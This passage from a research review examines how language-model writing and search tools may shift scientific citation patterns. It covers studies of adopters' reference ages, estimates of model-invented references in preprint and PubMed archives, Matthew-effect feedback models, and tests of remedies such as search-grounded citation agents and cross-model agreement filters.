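| Non-adopters | 9.0 years | 8.8 years | −0.2 |
| Estimated effect | | | −0.4 |

Adopters already cited work a year younger than non-adopters did, but the calculation removes this difference, along with the 0.2-year shift that both groups share. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without language models, which nobody can check directly.

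The study covers established researchers, since each author needed at least four preprints from 2018 to 2021. It also leaves out arXiv's main AI categories, which were growing unusually fast. It therefore largely omits machine learning, the subject of many of the experiments on citation bias.

### Small changes after adoption

| Archive | Citations to books | Median age of references | Citation counts of references |
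|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +14.1% | −0.44 years | −4.3% |
| bioRxiv | +7.8% | −0.22 years | −0.8% |
| SSRN | +2.5% (not significant) | −0.42 years | −0.9% (not significant) |
| All three | +11.9% | −0.38 years | −2.3% |

The last column is based on the average logarithm of the citation counts, which stops a few very famous papers from dominating. The 2.3% fall is tiny. If a typical reference had 100 citations before adoption, a typical reference afterwards would have about 98. More importantly, adopters' papers showed no sign of the strong tilt towards famous work seen in the experiments. The evidence that adopters turned to neglected work is much weaker.

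Even the small fall may only reflect the age of the references. Kusumegi and colleagues counted every reference's citations as of July 2024 and did not adjust for how long each had been collecting them. If a typical reference is eight years old and has gained citations at a steady rate, one that is 0.38 years younger would have about 5% fewer, which is more than the whole fall. This is only a rough guide, because papers don't gain citations steadily. But adopters may well have cited newer papers that were just as highly cited for their age, or slightly more so.

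The direction of the difference also depends on which papers are compared. In their supplement, Kusumegi and colleagues compare individual papers posted since ChatGPT's release. On arXiv, AI-assisted papers cited work with about 2% more citations than other papers from the same field and month did. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, the AI-assisted ones cited work with up to 1% fewer citations. On bioRxiv, there was no significant difference in either comparison.

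The shift towards newer work is better established. References in AI-assisted arXiv papers were 1.6 years newer than those in other papers, but only about 0.5 years newer than those in other papers by the same author. Most of the 1.6-year gap therefore reflects which authors use language models. The result for books is weaker, because the difference between papers by the same author was not significant on arXiv or bioRxiv.

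### What readers opened after Bing Chat

The study's other evidence comes from arXiv's web logs and does not depend on writing style. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft added a chat assistant based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million visits from the first half of that year to compare readers who reached arXiv through Bing with those who came from Google.

After the launch, Bing's readers opened books 26.3% more often relative to Google's readers. The median age of the works they opened fell by 0.18 years, or about two months, and those works had fewer citations.

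The logs don't show which people used the chat assistant and which clicked on an ordinary Bing result. If the assistant caused the change, its effect on the people who used it was probably larger than these figures. But any other change to Bing's results at about the same time could also have been the cause.

Both parts of the study end before deep-research tools and models trained to reason at length arrived. Its authors warn that later tools could strengthen, alter or reverse the effects.

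### Authors who already cited differently

More recent data confirm that authors who took up language models had different citing habits beforehand. In *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) followed 71,133 authors who published at least one paper as first author every year from 2023 to 2026. They used the same kind of detector and predicted how many AI-assisted abstracts each author would have, given the author's field, country, experience and other characteristics. They then compared authors who stayed below the prediction with those who matched or exceeded it.

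| Average age of references | Before 2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer AI-assisted abstracts than predicted | 10.50 years | 10.60 years |
| As many as predicted, or more | 9.75 years | 9.01 years |
| Gap | 0.75 years | 1.59 years |

Nearly half of the later gap existed before 2023. The rest arose mainly because the heavier users began citing newer work, and most of that change had happened by 2023–2024. Language models could explain this, but so could a tendency for people who adopt new tools quickly to also move quickly to new research topics. Kusumegi and colleagues' method removes a constant difference between the groups, but not one that would have grown anyway.

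The heavier users also reused sources from their earlier papers less often. The gap in the share of reused references grew from 3.2 percentage points before 2023 to 8.0 in 2025–2026. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well known the cited papers were, so the heavier users may have replaced their earlier sources with obscure papers or with widely cited ones.

*AI and the research assistant* (2026) identifies AI use from economists' own disclosures rather than from AI detectors. In 2,213 working papers, the references of authors who disclosed using AI were 0.77 years younger than those of other authors. The standard error was 0.61, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Authors who disclosed AI use were also far more likely to be writing about AI, which has a young literature. Leaving out papers on AI reduced one estimate of the gap to 0.54 years.

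### Do AI-assisted papers draw on more fields?

In health informatics, AI-assisted papers have more references than other recent papers and draw them from more varied topics, according to *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* by Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), which analyzed 69,209 papers. This would be expected if language models broaden what researchers read, but the comparison is between different authors, so it can't show that the tools caused the difference.

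In *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, Yan and Ni (2026) scored about two million biomedical articles from 2021 to 2024 for AI-like text and compared each author's work in the same field over time. Articles with more AI-like text already cited a wider range of fields in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The scores therefore partly reflect a human writing style that goes with broad citing.

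By 2024 the link between the score and broad citing was about two-thirds weaker. Yan and Ni suggest that AI may help researchers combine sources close to their own subject. A simpler explanation is that the score measured almost nothing but human style in 2021, but a mixture of human style and actual AI use by 2024. That change would weaken the link even if nobody cited differently.

### Counting invented references without identifying them

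An invented reference is better evidence that a model supplied part of a reference list than a turn of phrase is. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The researchers searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were probably not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles. That left 1.54% unmatched, which the researchers looked for in Google Scholar.

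Some real references still matched nothing, because of formatting errors or because no database listed them. This happened at a fairly steady rate until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that rate as ordinary error and count only the excess as invented. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 references matched nothing in 2022, and 1,270 did in 2025. They would then estimate that 270, or 0.27%, were invented in 2025, although nobody can say which ones.

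| Archive | References invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, assuming the trend continued after August, when the data end. Nearly two-thirds of the August total is for PubMed Central, where the researchers checked only a tenth of the papers.

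These shares are far below the rates of invented references in laboratory tests, because most references in a published paper did not come from a model's memory and authors catch some of the invented ones.

The method's weak point is its assumption that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. If researchers began citing more obscure reports, or preprints too new for the databases, the excess would grow even without invented references. However, the excess was larger in subfields where more abstracts looked AI-written, with a correlation of 0.44, and in individual papers with more AI-like abstracts. A general change in what people cite would not easily explain that.

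The estimate also misses some fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues checked only titles, so a real title with made-up authors would pass. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference could pass once enough authors had copied it.

The invented references are spread thinly across many papers, so a few reckless authors can't account for the total. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

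### Whose names appear on invented references

An invented reference often names a real scientist. Zhao and colleagues matched the names on arXiv references to author profiles, accepting a match only if the citing paper was on a similar subject to that person's work. Names on invented references were 22.2% less likely to match a profile than names on real ones.

When a name in an invented reference matched a real author, that author had, on average, 58.3% more citations and 68.8% more publications than authors cited in real references from the same month and field. Male names were 6.4 percentage points more common, which implies a share of roughly 91% instead of 84%. The invented references also listed fewer authors, as did the references GPT-4o cited from memory.

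The matching could exaggerate the bias towards prominent authors, because a made-up name can happen to match a real one, and someone with 300 papers is more likely than a beginner to have worked on something close to the citing paper's subject. The same bias may partly explain the excess of male names, if the most cited authors in these fields are more often men. Zhao and colleagues call the gender result suggestive.

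An invented reference probably does little for the career of anyone it names, since there is no paper to receive the citation. The real references in the same papers matter much more, because a model may have suggested some of those too. Zhao and colleagues found that these real references also leaned towards more productive and more cited authors, compared with references in papers from the same month and subfield with equally long reference lists.

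This fits the laboratory experiments, but the authors' inexperience could also explain it. In arXiv papers with invented references, the last authors had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than in comparable papers, and about a third had none. Newcomers may know mainly the famous names in a field and cite them with or without a model's help. The comparison of real references matched papers by date, subject and length of reference list, but not by the authors' experience.

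### How both findings can be true

Kusumegi and colleagues measured the fame of papers, while Zhao and colleagues measured the fame of authors. These measures can move in opposite directions. If a researcher writing about school start times replaces an old paper by a little-known author with a new one by a leading sleep scientist, the average fame of the cited authors rises, but the average fame of the cited papers may fall.

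| | Reference removed | Reference added |
|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 2012 | 2023 |
| Citations of the paper | 200 | 20 |
| Citations of its author's whole work | 1,000 | 30,000 |

Kusumegi and colleagues would count the researcher as having turned to less-cited work, while Zhao and colleagues would count the same researcher as having turned to a more prominent author. Adopters seem to cite newer papers, so this difference in measures could explain some of the conflict.

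The studies also cover different people. Kusumegi and colleagues' adopters were established researchers, and many of them may have used a model only to improve their English. Zhao and colleagues' comparison covered authors whose papers contained at least one invented reference. These authors are more likely to have taken references from a model, and they evidently did not check them all. A careful researcher who used a model to find papers would have removed any invented references and so would not be in this group.

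Kusumegi and colleagues' data stop in June 2024, so they barely cover the steepest rise in invented references, which began in the middle of that year. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came late because it followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants that produce citations automatically. If so, the earlier study mostly describes a time when scientists used language models to write, and the later one includes a time when more of them also used the models to find references.

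Kusumegi and colleagues' data could also contain a modest tilt toward highly cited papers without it showing in the average. If adopters took one reference in 20 from a model, and each had three times as many citations as the reference it replaced, the study's average would rise by about 6%. The shift to younger references could lower it by about 5%, nearly cancelling the increase. Comparing cited papers of the same age would settle whether the tilt exists.

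Kusumegi and colleagues have the stronger design because they compare the same authors before and after adopting language models. Their results are good evidence that adoption did not push established researchers strongly towards famous papers before mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues' results are more informative about what happens when authors let a model choose references, but the leaning in the real references could come from those authors.

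### Two biomedical counts, twenty times apart

A separate audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, found far fewer invented references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the researchers examined 2.5 million open-access articles in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 articles.

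By the last quarter of 2025, the rate was 51.3 invented references per 10,000 articles. The audit checked about 39 references per article, so about 0.013% of references were invented. Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central is 0.27%, about 20 times as high. The gap is harder to explain because the higher figure is from August, a few months earlier, and the rate was rising.

The main reason is probably that the teams checked different kinds of references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the articles in the *Lancet* audit contained 125.6 million references, but the researchers checked only those with a PubMed identifier, a number that the PubMed database assigns to each article it lists. An article that doesn't exist has no such number, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it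 carried another article's number.

The audit therefore left out 28.5 million references, which may include most of the invented ones. If they include all the invented ones, Zhao and colleagues' rate would mean that about 1.2% of the references without an identifier were invented, which is plausible.

The teams also used different standards of proof. Topaz and colleagues classified each reference separately, after filters designed to remove false alarms, and about 91% of the references they classed as invented were in fact invented. They did not estimate how many invented references the filters missed. Zhao and colleagues' excess reflects anything that made references harder to match after 2022, not only invention by models. The true rate for biomedical papers probably lies between the two teams' estimates, closer to the higher one, because the *Lancet* audit excluded the references most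 likely to be invented.

The audits differ much less on the trend, and both found the sharpest rise beginning in mid-2024. In the *Lancet* audit, one article in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also cites a report in *Nature* that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid references generated by AI.

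Language models may not be the only cause of invented references. Topaz and colleagues also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts and may themselves use language models. The same two authors published 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 invented references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria.

### Have citations become more concentrated?

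None of these results shows whether citations across science have become more unequal since 2022. The average citation count of a paper's references is a poor measure of this. If thousands of researchers who adopted AI tools replaced a variety of old references with the same new preprint, that average could fall at first even though citations had become more concentrated. A direct test would compare the top-decile share in AI-assisted and other papers by the same authors.

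Another possible measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper receives the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper receives nearly all of them. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) uses it to track citations in computer science year by year. But a field-wide figure combines AI-assisted papers with all the others and also changes when a new subject becomes popular, so it can't isolate the effect of language models.

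Longer reference lists could spread citations more widely because they leave more room for little-known papers. In Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment, the models' preferences stood out only when the number of citations was limited. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that the average number of references rose throughout. Recently the rise has sped up in the health and life sciences but levelled off in computer science and physics. They suggest that biomedical researchers have begun using language models to review the literature, though they did not test this.

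Credit could also shift towards the people who use the tools. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) found that papers with more AI-like writing received more citations in their first year. In the PLoS journals, papers above the study's threshold for AI-like writing averaged 2.72 first-year citations, compared with 2.28 for those below it. The link remained after the researchers accounted for author characteristics, discipline and journal, but it may exist because more ambitious authors adopt new tools sooner.

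In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues found that scientists who use AI gain more recognition, while research as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. But their definition of AI includes machine learning for analysing data, such as a neural network that classifies images of cells, and much of that work predates ChatGPT. Scientists who use such methods may crowd into topics with plentiful data, which has little to do with how a chatbot selects references.

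Bekkerman and colleagues found little narrowing of topics after 2022. The range of topics was flat in physics and mathematics, and in computer science it had been shrinking steadily since well before ChatGPT. Standard passages about licensing, data sharing and authors' roles accounted for most of the large apparent increase in similarity among health and life science papers after 2022.

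## Whether the bias feeds on itself

A tool that favours certain papers because of their abstracts will probably favour them about as much next year. Many critics expect the bias to grow instead, through a feedback loop. In this loop, tools suggest papers that already have many citations, and researchers copy the suggestions into their articles, which raises those papers' counts. Later tools then rank by the higher counts, or learn from text that mentions the same papers even more often.

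The feedback loop would run faster in some tools than in others. A search engine that ranks papers by citation count can change its rankings as soon as its database records a new citation, while a model that cites from memory can't change until its developer trains a new version.

The effect of this feedback loop depends on what share of citations come from tools, how much more the tools favour already-cited work than people do, and how many of the tools' suggestions users reject. If tools favoured such work only as much as people do, the Matthew effect would continue at its current strength.

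### Two papers and a formula

Price's rule, that papers gain citations in proportion to those they already have, is also known as preferential attachment. Golosovsky and Solomon (2013), in *The transition towards immortality*, use a more general version:

new citations per year = A × (k + k₀)^α

Here k is the number of citations a paper already has. The constant k₀ gives uncited papers a chance of a first citation, and A is a rate that falls as the paper ages. The exponent α sets how strongly past citations affect new ones. When α is 1, this is Price's rule. When α is above 1, a paper with ten times the citations of another gains more than ten times as many new ones.

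Suppose two equally old papers on school start times have 100 and 10 citations, and ignore k₀. If people choose every new citation in proportion to the papers' existing counts, the less-cited paper gets 10 of every 110 new citations, or 9.1%.

Now suppose tools choose 30% of the citations, in proportion to the counts raised to the power 1.3. The counts of 100 and 10 become weights of about 398 and 20, so the smaller paper gets 20/418, or 4.8%, of the tools' citations. Its overall share is 0.7 × 9.1% + 0.3 × 4.8% = 7.8%, about a seventh less than 9.1%.

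So far, the calculation shows only a bias. Repeating it as the citation counts change adds the feedback. The repetition here continues until the two papers have 1,100 citations between them.

| How the next 990 citations are divided | Smaller paper's final total |
|---|---|
| People choose all of them, in proportion to counts | 100 |
| Tools choose 30%, and the smaller paper's share stays at 7.8% | 87 |
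| Tools choose 30%, and everyone uses the latest counts | 70 |

The smaller paper ends up 30 citations short, 13 because of the original bias and 17 because of the feedback. Some of the feedback comes through people who never use the tools but respond to citation counts that the tools have changed.

Filtering weakens both effects. If users replaced half of the tools' choices with their own, the immediate loss would fall from 14% to 7%.

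### When growth is faster than proportional

Krapivsky and Redner's *Organization of Growing Random Networks* models a growing network in which each new paper cites one earlier paper, and a paper's chance of being cited grows with its citation count raised to an exponent. With an exponent below 1, very highly cited papers are rare. At exactly 1, the familiar pattern appears, in which most papers have few citations and a small number have a great many. Above 1, a single paper eventually receives a citation from nearly every other paper.

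*Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) describes a similar threshold in a model of web search. In the model, websites that start with a higher rank pull further ahead once a measure of users' bias towards high-ranked results exceeds 1.

Real literature is unlikely to reach the extreme result soon. *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* (2008) argues that if the exponent is only slightly above 1, a network can look like one with an exponent of 1 for a very long time. Old papers also need many more citations to keep attracting new ones, because in Golosovsky and Solomon's data, the rate A is about 60 times lower in a paper's tenth year than in its first. Any winner would probably dominate only its own topic, since a famous paper on school start times can't replace the references in an article on pacemakers.

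Copying references from other papers produces ordinary proportional growth and doesn't push the exponent above 1. Krapivsky and Redner also studied authors who sometimes pick a paper at random and cite one of its references instead of the paper itself. A paper with 100 citations is on 100 reference lists, so it is ten times as likely to be copied as a paper with ten. Asta can cite papers mentioned in the passages it quotes, so it may reproduce the Matthew effect in this way without making it steeper.

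### People may already exceed 1

The exponent of 1 for human authors in the example may be too low. Golosovsky and Solomon followed 40,195 physics papers published in 1984. For each year, they grouped papers with similar citation counts and calculated how many citations each group gained in the next year. The exponent was about 1 for young papers and rose to 1.28 as they aged. Most papers stopped gaining citations after six to ten years, while the most highly cited ones seemed likely to keep gaining them indefinitely.

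Golosovsky and Solomon list earlier studies of scientific citations that found exponents between 0.9 and 1.05. They attribute part of the difference from their own result to a common method that adds up citations across papers before fitting the curve. When they applied that method to their own data, they also got an exponent close to 1.

The result in this example depends heavily on the human exponent. If people choose with an exponent of 1.25, the smaller paper gets 5.3% of new citations without tools, and 5.2% when tools choose 30% of the citations with an exponent of 1.3. The tools then reduce the paper's share by only about 3%, although they are as biased as before.

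The constant k₀ also matters, especially for little-cited papers. *Characterizing and modeling citation dynamics* (2011) estimated it at 7.1 on average, which would raise the smaller paper's starting share from 9.1% to 13.8%. Golosovsky and Solomon estimated it at about 1.1 and found that the adding-up method gives higher values. If the higher estimate is right, a new paper's first few citations depend mostly on factors other than its citation count, so a loop based on counts would do it little harm at that stage.

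### How many citations tools choose

Surveys show how many researchers search with AI, but not how many of their citations come from it. *AI for content discovery and submission decisions* (2025), a Springer Nature report, found that 23% of researchers used AI tools to find content, while 65% used specialist search engines such as Google Scholar and 36% relied on recommendations from colleagues. The 3,825 respondents mostly used AI alongside other methods, according to Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute library's *Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Researchers from Springer Nature*.

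Elsevier's figures are higher. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* reports that 58% of researchers in its 2025 survey had used AI tools for work, up from 37% a year earlier, while 61% use AI to find and summarise new studies and 51% use it for literature reviews. The last two figures are presumably percentages of AI users, since 61% is more than the share who had used AI at all. That would make them about 35% and 30% of all respondents.

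Finding papers may not be researchers' main use of AI. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) found that they most often used it to test ideas, write code and draft papers.

This suggests that 30% was too high for tools' share of citations in 2025. If 23% of researchers used AI to search and took a third of their references from it, about 8% of citations would have come from tools. The smaller paper's immediate loss would then be under 4%. The figure of a third is a guess, and tools' share of citations has probably risen since, because adoption was growing quickly.

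The evidence on whether the tools favour famous work is even less settled. Models that cite from memory do so much more than human authors, but Asta's citations are less concentrated than human ones, and Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists cited slightly less-cited work after adopting language models. The feedback loop may therefore operate in only some tools.

### What users filter out

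Researchers check the tools' output at least some of the time. Tay's AI Search Evidence Wiki describes a small qualitative study in which researchers verified sources because the tools' answers sounded confident but did not make clear where the information came from.

Such checks could catch invented references and misreported findings without weakening the feedback loop. A famous paper that supports the sentence will pass, and the user may never learn that a little-known paper would have been better. Filtering could even worsen the bias. Authors surveyed by Teplitskiy and colleagues rated less-cited references lower when they could see the citation counts, so users who discard suggestions they consider minor may remove the obscure papers first.

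### Twelve rounds with a growing pool

Alemohammad and colleagues came closest to testing repeated use. They extended their single-round experiment to twelve rounds, using eight models from OpenAI and Google. They left out the Claude models, which could not keep to the ten-citation limit. Each model wrote 120 papers per round, and the researchers added these to the pool from which they drew the next round's panels. By the last round, model-written papers outnumbered the original 120 by eleven to one.

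| | First round | Twelfth round |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the pool | 120 | 1,440 |
| Real papers in a panel of 30, on average | 30 | 2.4 |
| How often models cited a real paper when shown it | 33% | 63% |
| Real papers' share of all citations | 100% | 15.6% |

The last two rows move in opposite directions because real papers became scarce. A model that makes ten citations and always cites real papers first would have a 33% chance of citing any given paper in a panel of 30 real papers. In a panel with only two real papers, it would cite both every time, but together they would receive only two of the ten citations. The actual models had a weaker preference for real papers. Random choice would have given real papers about 8% of the citations in the last round, and they received roughly twice that share.

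The researchers tested this explanation by comparing each real paper with itself across panels. Within a single round, the random draw put the same paper in some panels with few other real papers and in others with more. Each additional real paper lowered its chance of being cited by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the model. As expected, the effect was not significant for the models that barely preferred real papers.

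Real papers may have gained partly because later model-written papers were less attractive to cite, so competition may not explain the whole rise. When real papers still made up half the pool, the models cited real and model-written papers almost equally often. In the last round, the models cited 39.6% of the first-generation model-written papers they were shown, but only about 28% of those from most later generations.

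Alemohammad and colleagues say this is not a citation feedback loop, because a citation never made a paper more likely to appear in a later panel. Citations also could not change the models' preferences, because the researchers hid the citation counts and did not retrain the models. Papers did influence later rounds through their content, since the models wrote new papers from the panels they saw, but those panels included both cited and uncited papers.

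The experiment therefore shows the effect of a fixed preference as the literature grows, but not whether citations would strengthen that preference, because it removes the step by which they could. Concentration also did not build up over the rounds. The most-cited tenth of papers received 9 to 15 percentage points more than chance in the first round and 2 to 11 points more in the last, although the growing pool makes the two ranges hard to compare exactly.

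A large increase in AI-written papers could strengthen the Matthew effect even if no tool recommended references. Schrepel (2026), in *The Matthew Effect at Scale*, argues that when papers become easy to write but attention stays scarce, the gains in reputation go mainly to established scholars. The twelve-round experiment used invented author names, so this effect could not occur in it.

### What happened when journals went online

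Researchers had a similar argument about online journals. Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, used a database of 34 million articles and combined their citations from 1945 to 2005 with records of when journals went online. As more issues became available online, authors cited newer work and concentrated their citations on fewer articles and journals. Evans suggested that searching and following links leads researchers quickly to the prevailing opinion, which could speed up consensus and narrow the range of ideas they build on.

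In *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) replied that citations were spreading out. They measured the share of papers that received 80% of the citations made within two years of publication. A higher share means citations are less concentrated.

| Field | 1990 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24% | 33% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 23% | 28% |
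| Social sciences | 19% | 28% |

They found no trend in the humanities, where 7.2% of papers received 80% of the citations in 2005.

Larivière and colleagues also used Evans's measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each paper's share of citations. It fell too, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because, as they acknowledge, an increase in the number of papers can lower the index by itself. If 100 papers share citations equally, the index is 0.01, and if 200 do, it is 0.005.

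Their data also don't show which journals were online. Online access could have narrowed citations, as Evans found, while something else had a larger opposite effect. Larivière and colleagues consider this and conclude that Evans's effect must be either marginal or an artefact.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether uncited papers are included. Suppose two papers have ten citations each, four have five each and four have none. Later, each of the uncited papers gains one citation and nothing else changes. The Gini coefficient for all ten papers falls from 0.50 to 0.40, meaning citations are more evenly distributed. But if only cited papers are included, the sample grows from six papers to ten and the coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.40.

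Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found this pattern in real data from 1980 to 2020. Concentration fell by 5% to 8% when they included uncited papers, but rose by 4% to 7% when they worked backwards from reference lists, as Evans did, and left uncited papers out. The share of papers still uncited after ten years, ignoring self-citations, fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute this mainly to the growing role of Asia and Europe in science, which has little to do with search.

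The fall in concentration also lasted only from about 1990 until sometime between 2005 and 2010. After that, concentration levelled off or rose, depending on the method. This could be a delayed effect of online search, but the study did not test that.

Online search did not produce the runaway concentration of citations that a strong feedback loop would imply. But it could have had a moderate effect that other changes hid, and the same could happen with AI tools. A study of AI's effect on concentration will also need to count papers that nobody cites, because otherwise new attention to obscure work could look like growing inequality.

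### Pooley's case that AI tools entrench hierarchy

The media scholar Jefferson Pooley argues in LSE Impact's *The Matthew effect in AI summary* that academic AI tools will carry old inequalities into new hierarchies. According to Feedbagel's summary of the essay, *AI research tools risk entrenching academic biases through the Matthew effect*, the tools summarise and rank because there is too much to read, so they have to select what gets attention. They were trained on a literature in which attention was already unequal, and will therefore tend to favour prominent scholars and push others further aside. Pooley adds that this bias will be increasingly difficult to audit.

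Joyner (2026), in *From model collapse to citation collapse*, has a similar worry about AI-written literature reviews and compares the problem to model collapse, in which AI systems get worse as they learn from more AI-generated material. Joyner is particularly concerned that AI-driven search will reduce the impact of new research.

The experiments on citing from memory support Pooley's claim that models absorb the existing inequality. The claim that the tools will amplify it over time is a prediction that depends on how each tool searches. Pooley's point about auditing is stronger, because users can at least see a ranking by citation count, whereas the models in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment shared preferences that took thousands of choices to detect.

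*Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) says that a common set of references helps scientists coordinate, but that relying too heavily on recommendations crowds out less mainstream ideas. A feedback loop that concentrates citations could therefore help a field at first and harm it only later.

### The case that semantic search helps obscure papers

Critics have made the same accusation against web search engines as against AI tools, under the name "googlearchy". Popular pages rank high, so more people visit and link to them, which makes them rank higher still. *The egalitarian effect of search engines* tested this with traffic data and simulations and found instead that search sent more visitors to less popular pages than following links alone would have.

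The explanation is that a popular site has an advantage only among the pages that match a query, and a specific query may match few popular sites. Someone who follows links has no such filter, so they keep arriving at the pages with the most links.

Semantic search, which compares embeddings, could help little-known papers in the same way. A researcher who finds papers through other papers' reference lists will keep finding the most-cited ones. An embedding search for "later school start times in rural districts" could rank an uncited case study first because it is closest in meaning. If such tools chose 30% of citations with an exponent of 0.8, the smaller paper in the example would get 10.5% of new citations instead of 9.1%, and the extra citations would raise its share of later ones.

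Asta's relatively even spread of citations fits this account, but it is not a direct test. A direct test would use the same questions and index and change only the ranking method. The benefit could also disappear after the search, if a model disproportionately selects well-known papers from the results or if the tool reranks the results by citation count.

Not all obscure papers would benefit equally. If a tool's model is biased toward core methods over applications, as the models in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment seemed to be, the tool could bring an unknown methods paper to many readers while still passing over a rural case study.

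## Tests of remedies

A remedy for one citation problem can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Invented references are the easiest to deal with, because software can look up each title and flag those it can't find. Such checks can't detect a bias towards famous papers, because the references are all real.

### Searching for every reference

A tool can't invent a paper if it cites only records it has found in a database. In *ReCite*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent on this principle. The agent finds the places in a paragraph that need a citation, works out what each citation is for, searches Semantic Scholar and checks whether the paper it finds supports the claim. If not, it changes the search terms and searches again.

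The researchers tested the agent on 200 paragraphs from computer-science papers and compared its citations with the authors' own. The score combined the share of the agent's citations that were right with the share of the authors' citations that it found. The agent scored 39%, and the best general model in a similar workflow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 33%.

The agent usually cited a different paper from the one the authors chose, even though every paper was real. The score doesn't measure whether the agent's choices were more famous. Fame could still influence the agent, because it sees each candidate's citation count when it checks the evidence.

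### Keeping references that recur

Naser proposes two filters that need no database. One keeps a reference only if it appears in several models' answers to the same prompt. The other keeps it only if it appears again when the user repeats the prompt to the same model.

| Who named the title | Share that were real |
|---|---|
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |
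| A model in one of three runs | 28.6% |
| A model in at least two of three runs | 88.9% |

Naser also gives 91.8% for three models. Both figures can be right if 91.8% applies to exactly three models, since the rate rises to 97% for five or more.

Naser describes the first filter as a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting a single model. That figure compares the filter's 95.6% with 16.5% for titles that only one model named, the least reliable part of a model's output. Across all the models, 58% of references were real, so the gain for an ordinary user is much smaller.

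The filters may also work less well than these figures suggest when models cite from memory. If the calculation includes answers that used the lists Naser supplied, it will overstate how strongly agreement between models indicates that a paper exists, because several models would often have picked the same real papers from those lists.

Both filters discard many titles. For most pairs of models, only 15% to 25% of the titles listed by either model were listed by both. If the two lists are equally long, a user who keeps only the shared titles loses 60% to 74% of each list. Some of the lost titles belong to real papers, including some that a model listed under a slightly wrong title and that a database search could have found.

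### Why agreement may favour famous papers

Models remember famous papers more reliably, so a rule that requires several models to remember the same paper will probably favour famous ones. Suppose specialists list 20 papers on school start times, of which eight are famous and twelve little known. Each model has a 60% chance of naming any given famous paper from memory and a 20% chance of naming any given little-known one, and the models' answers are independent. These are the real papers that would remain, on average:

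| Rule | Famous papers, of 8 | Little-known papers, of 12 | Famous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one model and look up every title | 4.8 | 2.4 | 67% |
| Ask three and keep what all three name | 1.7 | 0.1 | 95% |
| Ask three and keep what at least two name | 5.2 | 1.2 | 81% |
| Ask ten and keep what at least three name | 7.9 | 3.9 | 67% |
| Ask ten and look up every title | 8.0 | 10.7 | 43% |

The number of little-known papers lost depends on how many models the user asks. Naser's rule, which requires three models out of ten to name a paper, gives a list whose papers are no more famous than those on a single model's list, but it drops nearly two-thirds of the little-known papers that the ten models found between them. Looking up the titles instead would have kept those papers. Real models tend to have memorized the same papers, which would make all these differences smaller.

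Naser did not report citation counts for the references that passed the filters, so the audit can't show how large the effect is, though it does contain a hint. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed least with the other models, and its real references had a median of only 362 citations. The two GPT-5 models agreed with each other far more than most pairs, and their medians were above 1,000. Xu and colleagues also found that the real references that recurred most often were very well-known papers.

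Naser's third check uses only the form of a reference. Invented references tend to have recent dates and few authors, and a classifier trained on such features gave an invented reference a more suspicious score than a real one 88% of the time. For references from models left out of its training data, the average was 83%, and for Kimi K2.5 it was only 67%. The scores are useful for deciding which references to look up first, but using them as a filter could create a new bias against real papers that are recent and have one author.

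### Changing the prompt

When a model cites from memory, asking it for recent papers to correct a bias increases the share of references it invents. Among the models Naser tested, the increase ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout. Such a request is safer with a tool that searches for papers.

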